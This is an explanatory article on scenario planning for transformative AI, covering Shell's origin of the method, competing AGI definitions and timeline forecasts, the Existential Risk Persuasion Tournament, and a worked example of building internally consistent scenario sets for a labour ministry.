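# Scenario planning for transformative AI and disagreement about timelines

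## What scenarios are, and what people disagree about when they disagree about timelines

Scenario planning means writing several accounts of how the future could unfold and testing plans against each one. Military strategists and oil companies adopted it in the decades after the Second World War. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence, where informed people's forecasts differ by decades for what sounds like the same event.

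A *scenario* is an account of how the future could unfold, whose author can explain how all its assumptions could be true at once. Planners use scenarios to test plans, not to predict what will happen. A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen or when, usually with a probability. In the AI field, a *timeline* is an estimate of when developers will reach a stated milestone. "There is a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040" is both a forecast and a timeline. "Suppose human-level AI comes in 2040 because chips stay scarce until then. What would a ministry wish it had done by 2030?" is the start of a scenario.

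### Origins of the method

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research institute RAND Corporation, developed scenarios in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought the method into business. The economist Pierre Wack directed this work from 1971 to 1981 and described it in two articles for the Harvard Business Review. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalled that he and his colleagues at Shell's French company knew Kahn's approach and wondered what it could do for corporate planning.

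Since 1965 Shell had planned with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. The company's longer-range studies suggested that oil would shift from a buyers' market to a sellers' market and that the producing countries would gain power over the price. A planning system based on forecasts was of little use if they were likely to be wrong, so in 1971 Shell began to try scenarios alongside it.

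The early attempts were disappointing. Planners in France combined two possible values for each of two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, but managers could not use the four scenarios that resulted. Wack later called such scenarios "first-generation", meaning that they put numbers on uncertainties everyone can already see, such as whether oil will cost $20 or $40 a barrel. Two AI scenarios that differ only in whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2045 would have the same weakness.

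Shell's planners then studied the people who would make the decisions. They compared each oil-producing country's reserves with its ability to spend the income, and found no country with plenty of both. The countries with the most oil to spare had little reason to pump it as fast as consumers wanted. Wack called such a development a "predetermined element", one whose causes are already in place though its consequences have not yet appeared. He compared it to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which lets anyone predict a flood downstream some days later. The date and size of the price rise stayed uncertain.

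In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top management two families of scenarios, one in which oil supply was disrupted and one in which it stayed sufficient. They nicknamed one of the scenarios with sufficient supply "three miracles" because it required huge new reserves in every oil region at once, producers willing to drain their fields for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. The team used it to show managers how much their business-as-usual outlook took for granted.

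The scenarios had placed the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Shell had prepared for the event without knowing its date, and the preparation was only partial. By Wack's account, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after the presentation. Wack was also describing work he took part in. According to a later history in Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future".

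By the time of the 1973 scenarios, Shell's planners regarded the disruption as certain, but many managers did not, so the planners added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came 5 or 15 years late. Shell needed about 5 years to bring a new facility into service and about 15 to pay it off. The planners used the phantoms to measure how much the company would regret preparing for a disruption that had not yet come.

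### What a scenario is not

Scenarios also differ from simulations, which compute what follows from a set of inputs and rules. Shell's planners used simulations inside their scenarios, running the oil shock before, during and after a business downturn to see how deep the slump would go. But changing one input while holding the others fixed does not produce a scenario. Wack insisted that a single variable never moves alone in the real world, according to a blog's summary (Futurescreening, 2015) of Chermack and Coons's study of his papers. A planner who doubles oil demand in a scenario also has to work out what happens to prices, investment and politics.

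Analysts choose a worst case for its severity, while a set of scenarios normally includes at least one future without surprises. Wack thought this surprise-free scenario rarely comes to pass but considered it essential, because managers tend to reject the whole set if they recognise none of their own expectations in it. Scenarios must also be usable. In the sequel, *Shooting the Rapids* (1985), Wack recalls complimenting a futurist on his six beautifully written scenarios, then telling him, when pressed, that they were "impenetrable".

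In practice, scenarios and forecasts overlap more than their definitions suggest. Some authors publish a detailed scenario, later compare it with events, and adjust their forecasts. Scenarios can be used this way, but readers should know whether the author intends it.

### Transformative AI, AGI and three kinds of arrival

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, defines it slightly more loosely as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Both definitions are based on the AI's effects, so a narrow system could qualify, for instance by ending energy scarcity or by making a dictatorship very hard to overthrow.

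*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by ability. A RAND report that reviews how people forecast AGI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), mainly defines it as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and its human authors directed, checked and revised it.) The report also lists rival definitions. Some researchers require AI to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Others require it to set and pursue complex goals by itself, or to automate nearly all of AI research. One group adapts psychological tests to score systems against a well-educated adult, and on this measure GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

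The same term can also have different definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term common in surveys, has meant both AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person and machines that outperform humans at every task, which is a far higher bar. Sarma and colleagues use both definitions, and in one place they give the easier one for survey results that were based on the harder one.

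Their most useful distinction concerns the word "arrival", for which they separate three stages:

- **Capability:** an AI system with the ability in question exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** companies build the ability into widely used products or workflows.
- **Societal transformation:** the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

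AI researchers usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The time between capability and transformation is uncertain. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Convergence Analysis adds that "adoption" may be the wrong concept if the AI consists of agents that act on their own goals, since the speed of change would then depend on those agents' goals and abilities.

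Scott Alexander, a writer on AI and forecasting, estimates the stages separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives a 50 per cent chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, will be shorter than ten years. (*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, governments and households once it exists.) Medians of two uncertain quantities do not strictly add up, but together his estimates suggest that AI will be doing half of those jobs about a decade after 2034.

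These distinctions affect decisions. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in policy exercises in 2024 recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

### Current forecasts and their conditions

The earliest dates come from the group behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave dates for an "Automated Coder", a milestone that concerns only software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become slightly shorter. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed none. They clarified that their forecasts now apply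 only to a world in which AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have strong records on ordinary forecasting questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. It released its latest round in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covers 1,580 people, the response rate was about 10 per cent, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

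Sarma and colleagues give a median for early 2026 from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The newest survey is a small online poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes the poll.

| Source | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder: an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Medians: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Ambiguous at the time |
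| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026 | The same | Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Metaculus, early 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI by the site's own criteria, an easier target than many definitions | Median about 2033 | None reported |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Commercially available AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Medians: 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Most panellists agree before 2100 that such AI exists |
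| AI Impacts, September 2026, in Portfolio | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 50% by 2042 | Science continues undisrupted (wording of the 2023 round) |
| The same survey | Every occupation is automatable | 50% by 2098 | None reported |
| Cybernews, October 2026, in Playtech | AI performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its training | 22% say it exists already; a further 24% expect it within two years | None reported |

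The AI Futures figures may already be out of date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve AI. It is part of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, so it is a different event from the Automated Coder.

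Nobody in the table gives a date for the transformation of society. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest when it also asked its panel how large an impact AI will have had by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance to an impact like that of electricity, 24 per cent to one like that of agriculture, and 11 per cent to one like that of the rise of humans.

### What definitions explain

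The largest gap in the table, 56 years, is within a single survey. AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds by 2042 when asked about tasks and by 2098 when asked about occupations. That gap is larger than the one between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an even wider gap in the survey's previous round, between 2047 and 2116.

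Slow diffusion, the obvious explanation, may not account for the gap. Sarma and colleagues say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the published summary uses the phrase "fully automatable", which is about what machines could do. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that beat humans at every task should be able to take over every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, and suspect that the definitions and the phrasing each play a part. It seems safest to conclude that many respondents do not have one settled date in mind, and that the question partly shapes the answer.

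Forecast dates also depend on the conditions attached to them. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80 per cent chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, and the median year of 2050 applies only if that happens. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. They would reach even odds some time between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the experts' conditional probability rises to 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that governments don't slow AI down, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown can accept those dates and still expect the events to happen later.

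### What remains when definitions are fixed

Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, and in one important comparison the harder milestone has the earlier forecast. The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone beyond the Automated Coder, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a harder standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th-percentile professional. Halstead nevertheless gives a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and, allowing for automated hardware research, considers it quite unlikely that the further step would take more than five years. On those numbers the harder milestone is more likely than not by about 2035, some fifteen years before the panel's median for the easier one. The panel's requirements of commercial availability, limited cost and general recognition,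 and the AI Futures Project's assumption of unhindered progress, could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

Other disagreements remain even when people use the same definition. Anthropic, an AI company, predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that prediction precise enough to test, then gave it a probability of about 6 per cent. What counts as success is even clearer for the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave a 30 per cent chance.

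Disagreement between people about timelines is different from one person's uncertainty. The typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Two experts who both gave this forecast would be unsure when AGI will arrive, but they would not disagree about it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share a definition, a model and most of their evidence, were still two years apart in April. Part of the reason is that they feed different estimates into the model, and a simplified version in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes it possible to see how much such estimates matter. It starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The time left until an Automated Coder is then

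months = *D* × log₂[(*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)],

where *U*₀ is today's uplift, *U*₁ the uplift at which the milestone falls, and *D* the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2, 20 and 5. They give about 21 months from August 2026, or the spring of 2028.

People already disagree about today's uplift. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in an internal survey. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, the Automated Coder arrives in the autumn of 2027 with an uplift of 4 and in the spring of 2030 with an uplift of 1.04.

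## Why plan for several futures instead of one date

Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder moves by about two and a half years when a single disputed estimate changes. A planner could respond by looking for the most trustworthy forecast and preparing for its date. Advocates of scenario planning think this is a mistake. Their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can show that forecasts of AGI are reliable.
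2. Informed people still disagree about advanced AI after long discussion.
3. Some decisions cannot wait until they agree.

In a 2024 post for Convergence Analysis, Katzke argued that governments, companies and funders should prepare for a range of futures. Sarma and colleagues made a similar case to American policymakers in 2026. Both want planners to use forecasting alongside scenarios.

### Track records

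The usual way to judge forecasters is to compare their past forecasts with what happened. This is barely possible for AGI, because it would be a one-time event and by most definitions has not occurred. Some old predictions have failed because their dates passed, but none can be confirmed until AGI arrives.

Past predictions of when AI would arrive are not encouraging. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, cited by Sarma and colleagues, analysed 95 of them and could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they wrote, though this finding rests on a small dataset.

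Short-run questions about AI provide a partial substitute. One analysis of Metaculus's 2019 tournament on AI progress found that the predictions only narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who studied a different set of AI questions, thought Metaculus did better, but agreed that questions about AI tend to be harder than most. Katzke's post gives a Brier score of 0.207 for the yes-or-no questions. This is the average squared error of the forecasts, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

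More recent evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on particular threats forecast dangers to humanity and many shorter-run outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts 8.6 per cent. Across that and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and domain experts 24.6 per cent. The participants also expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they were not simply sceptical about technology.

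Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extends the current trend, or even one that assumes nothing will change. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

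The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views about long-run risk were all close to zero. A planner therefore cannot use these results to decide which side to believe about the long run. The results also do not prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because nobody yet knows who was right about those. The next group of answers is due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts gave it 9 per cent.

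### How much the wording matters

The wording of a question seems to move AI forecasts by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast was 2047 for a question about tasks and 2116 for one about occupations. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

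*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists differences between the questions, besides their wording, that may help explain the different answers. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking through hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have ignored the instruction about adoption.

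The same survey contains a cleaner test. AI Impacts asked a random half of its respondents to name the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was to be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The questions were otherwise identical. Respondents who gave years put a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it weights them equally, and its published estimate of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

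Changing the milestone can also change the forecast a great deal. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 50 per cent chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that, in a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave only a 3.8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. The two forecasts are compatible, because an advanced system need not transform society. But a minister who heard only the first would have a very different idea of what superforecasters expect from one who heard only the second.

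### The persuasion tournament

Katzke's post quotes AI Impacts researchers, who concluded that their respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask". They reasoned partly that when answers differ widely, few can be close to the truth. Discussion might help if people disagree mainly because they have not heard each other's arguments.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce good shared estimates. Participants began by forecasting alone. Then, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and experts joined separate online groups. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new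 individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work. The organisers offered bonuses for combining persuasive arguments with accurate predictions of what other participants would say. They were testing whether such predictions could be an early sign of reliability on questions that will stay open for decades.

Domain experts and superforecasters did not converge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

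Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners who adjusted their probabilities to fit each piece of evidence. They find it less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, they report that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried the others were.

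The most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well in their forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators. The next few years are therefore unlikely to settle their long-term dispute, because neither group will learn much about it from events that both predicted.

The tournament is weaker evidence about timelines than about risk, because its best-known disagreement was about extinction rather than the date of AGI. The two are connected, though. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk from AI when told to suppose that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. The sample was also unusual. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. According to a comment on the announcement, about half of the experts dropped out, compared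 with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The format may also have contributed. Participants debated in written comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the details by then. Another thought calls would have worked better. Several months of debate in this format did not produce agreement, which leaves open what a better format might achieve.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that the respondents who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, and could shrink as people learn them. However, people who are already worried are more likely to read that research. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, who work in the same organisation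 and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They suggest that AI forecasting may resemble what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, whose members do not yet share standards for what counts as evidence. In that case, more data might not be enough to settle the disagreement.

The argument for scenario planning doesn't require permanent disagreement, only disagreement that lasts longer than the time available to decide.

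### Decisions that cannot wait

If preparing for an event takes longer than the warning is likely to allow, the decision to prepare cannot wait for the warning. Shell needed five years to build new facilities, so it could not wait for the oil price to rise before it started. Governments face similar delays. Sarma and colleagues point out that research programmes take years to mature and that setting up a retraining system or improving unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work. If officials begin only when large numbers of people have lost their jobs, those people will go without help when they most need it.

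Some dangers may come without useful warning. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not a company sells it. Governments that want to detect such an ability before release need testers with the right skills and access to the model, and they have to arrange both in advance.

This premise holds for decisions with long lead times and for dangers that appear suddenly, but not for all of AI policy. A labour ministry that already has a retraining programme to expand, for example, can wait to see which occupations lose work before it decides whom to retrain. Waiting is often sensible because the ministry will know more later and can avoid spending money on the wrong people.

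Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that much of the preparation they recommend would come too late if AGI arrived that soon. They take this as a reason to start now and to favour measures that institutions can finish quickly.

### The comparison with defence planning

Defence ministries routinely prepare for events without waiting for their analysts to agree on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues cite a conflict over Taiwan and an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Planners choose contingencies that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle unprepared. Sarma and colleagues want planning for AGI to work the same way. They add that plans for the more demanding cases often turn out to be useful in easier ones.

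A government can draft a plan for AGI in 2030 without believing AGI will probably arrive then, just as a general can draft a plan for a war that will probably not happen. People can also agree about what to do while disagreeing about the odds. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed eightfold, yet both groups prioritised AI when asked where additional resources should go.

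It is less persuasive about what the plans should contain. Defence planners know roughly what an invasion involves, because there have been many, and they can count an adversary's ships. Nobody has comparable experience of AGI. Calling a scenario "plausible" also involves an unstated judgement about its likelihood. A defence ministry, for example, doesn't plan for most conceivable wars because it considers them too improbable.

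### Objections

Some forecasts work, at least for the inputs to AI. The computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and specific dates for AGI as weak ones. The rating measures how consistent and independent a signal is, though, not how well it predicts AGI. It is harder to predict what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model estimated this by comparing the computing power available to AI developers with estimates of what the human brain uses. Those estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The model originally gave a median date of about 2050, and analysts who applied newer trends to similar models got dates around 2030.

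A planner can accept this objection without giving up scenarios. Growth in computing power over the next few years looks somewhat like Wack's predetermined elements, since companies have already committed much of the money. The scenarios can all assume the same growth and differ on what the extra computing power achieves.

Forecasters have also changed their minds as evidence came in, as they should. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that all five groups of forecasters it examined had shortened their estimates in recent years. The median forecast on Metaculus fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This is a good reason to take early arrival seriously, but a poor reason to plan around the most recent forecast, because anyone who had done so in 2020 would have had to start again within six years. The review also concluded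 that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

It is also unclear how closely the revisions follow the evidence. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts' date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, while its dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of those moved later. Smaller changes are to be expected for the specific tasks because their dates were closer to begin with, but the contrast is still striking. Several groups revising their dates in the same direction is stronger evidence if they reached their views independently, but Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives.

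The remaining objection is that money and attention a government spends on a speculative future are unavailable for present problems. Rules written too early may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and may discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the possible harm is large enough, the argument for preparing "just in case" can justify almost any expense. Adding more scenarios makes this worse, since each one adds its own precautions.

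Scenario planners therefore have to leave out some futures and give others less money. Katzke accepts in the post that a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that someone then has to decide which group is more likely. Katzke recommends scenarios partly because they show planners which uncertainty would change their choice of strategy, and therefore what to ask forecasters.

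## How scenarios are built and checked for consistency

A planner who wants to know which uncertainty would change a decision has to begin with the decision. Methods for building scenarios vary, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Choose the decision and the period it covers.
2. List the *parameters*, meaning features of the future that matter to the decision and could turn out in several ways.
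3. Give each parameter a few possible values.
4. Combine the values in every possible way.
5. Strike out the combinations that could not hold together.
6. Pick a small, contrasting set from those that remain.
7. Write a narrative for each one, explaining how the world gets there.

Striking out combinations is the check for *internal consistency*. To pass, a combination needs a mechanism that could make all its assumptions true together.

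### Choosing parameters and values

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published an unusually detailed account of how it built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff began with 25 parameters that could change major policy or investment choices. They cut these to nine by removing parameters that act mainly through others or mainly follow from them. For example, they dropped public backlash against AI because it would matter mainly by slowing development or making a treaty more likely, and job loss because it depends largely on how much AI systems can do by themselves.

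A different decision can justify a different list of parameters. A labour ministry would almost certainly need to include job loss, even if it follows from other parameters. It also matters who is planning. Katzke, in a post for Convergence Analysis, points out that one actor may be able to change a parameter that another has to take as given. A small company can only wait to see whether governments agree on safety standards, but a government can negotiate them.

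Values need thresholds, or people will later disagree about which scenario they are in. The Centre limited each of its nine parameters to two values, yes or no. Automated AI research counts as a "yes" if AI agents could speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not companies use them that way. Having only two values keeps the number of combinations down, but a threefold and a thirtyfold speed-up both count as "yes".

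### A worked example

Suppose a labour ministry has to decide how large a retraining programme it should have ready in ten years. Its staff choose four parameters:

- **Capability** stalls, grows steadily or accelerates.
- **AI research:** AI does most of it, or does not.
- **Adoption** by employers is gradual or rapid.
- **Job loss** is limited or massive. The staff borrow a threshold from the Centre's discarded parameter and call it massive if AI raises unemployment by at least five percentage points.

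That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The staff then look for pairs of values that cannot occur together:

- **Stalled capability with AI doing most AI research.** They reason that AI systems able to do most of the research would keep improving AI. This removes four combinations and leaves 20.
- **Accelerating capability without AI doing most AI research.** They doubt that human researchers could sustain an acceleration by themselves. This removes four more and leaves 16.
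- **Gradual adoption with massive job loss.** Employers cannot replace large numbers of workers with systems that few of them use. Six of the original combinations contain this pair, but two have already gone, so 12 remain.

Someone then proposes to exclude scenarios that combine stalled capability with rapid adoption, because employers would lose interest in a technology that had stopped improving. That removes two more and leaves ten.

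| Capability | AI does most AI research | Gradual adoption, limited job loss | Rapid adoption, limited job loss | Rapid adoption, massive job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | No | Kept | Excluded last | Excluded last |
| Grows steadily | No | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Grows steadily | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Accelerates | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The last exclusion is doubtful. An employer who expects a much better system next year has a reason to delay adopting the current one, and that reason disappears when progress stops. Software companies would also have time to build reliable products around models that no longer change every few months. A combination needs only one workable mechanism to be kept, so the ministry should probably keep all 12. One of the two it would restore, stalled capability with massive job loss, is important to its decision because officials who watch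 only the progress of AI models would see no reason to expand retraining.

None of the exclusions rules out acceleration with gradual adoption, though it might look just as odd. Capability can accelerate inside AI companies while hospitals and banks are still waiting for regulatory approval, insurance and trained staff. A ministry that excluded this combination would be assuming that adoption keeps pace with capability.

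### From combinations to narratives

Twelve scenarios are too many for most officials to use. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual criteria for a good scenario: it should be plausible (meaning only that it could happen), internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case.

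The ministry could choose these four:

- steady growth without automated research, with gradual adoption and limited job loss, as its surprise-free scenario
- a stall with rapid adoption and massive job loss
- acceleration with gradual adoption and limited job loss
- acceleration with rapid adoption and massive job loss

It would lose some variety, such as steady growth with automated research, but officials could remember all four and compare their plans against each.

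A combination of values describes an end state, and the narrative has to describe the events that lead to it. The sequence of events also needs checking, because it can be inconsistent even when each step seems reasonable. In an example Abdelwahed and colleagues base on the oil crisis, a united cartel imposes an embargo and later splits. Either event could happen, but unless someone lifts the embargo, the story ends with a divided cartel enforcing a joint policy. In the ministry's acceleration scenarios, AI has to take over most AI research before that research can drive the acceleration.

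*Polyscene* is also the name of their software, which builds narratives automatically and checks the whole sequence of events against rules of this kind. They gave it the relations among six countries as of January 2021 and allowed up to five events. It produced eight conflict narratives, and each of the three wars that broke out among those countries by January 2026 was the ending of one of them. In a second trial, on shipping, the scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they ran these trials, so the results are weaker evidence than correct predictions would be.

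The Centre for Future Generations wrote its narratives year by year. When a scenario lacked an important development, such as powerful models that anyone can download, the Centre explained why. It also added figures for each scenario. The computing power used in the largest training runs initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenarios and 3.5-fold in the fastest. Such figures make scenarios easier to compare, but they do not show that the assumptions are consistent with each other. Song, Zhang and Lu warn in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency* that energy models can produce scenarios that are "numerically coherent yet internally contradictory".

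### Sets with one or two parameters

The simplest scenario sets vary a single parameter. For example, the economist Anton Korinek's three scenarios differ in when AGI arrives, and Anthropic's three differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. According to Convergence Analysis, Anthropic applies the same two lines of work, making AI safer and measuring how safe it is, to all three. In the optimistic scenario, developers make AI safe and can show that they have. In the pessimistic one, they fail and can use the failure as evidence to convince others that the problem can't be solved.

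A set of scenarios that varies only one parameter works well if a single uncertainty dominates the decision. Scenarios that varied only AI capability would be of little use to a labour ministry, because job losses could be limited or massive if capability stalled.

Workshops often use a two-by-two grid. Participants choose two drivers, commonly those they consider most uncertain, and combine two extremes of each to make four scenarios. The ministry might combine stalled or accelerating capability with gradual or rapid adoption. This method is quick and easy to explain, but it leaves the other parameters to whoever writes the narratives. In the two scenarios with rapid adoption, the writer has to choose between limited and massive job loss, and readers may never learn that there was a choice. The grid also has four corners even if some of the combinations are impossible. If the ministry believed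 employers would ignore a stalled technology, it would have to leave the corner for stalled capability and rapid adoption empty.

Planners can add more values and parameters. Katzke combines Korinek's three arrival times with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty in a grid of nine scenarios. Katzke thinks planners can usually reason through every combination of up to about four to six parameters, depending on how many values each has.

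### What is lost when parameters are assessed singly

*Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios* (Hua and Belfield, 2023) examines whether European competition law could still restrain AI companies as the technology advanced. It uses five parameters. Four have three values each: the capability of AI, the speed of development, the input in shortest supply, and the number of leading developers. The fifth has six values, which cover whether the developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations.

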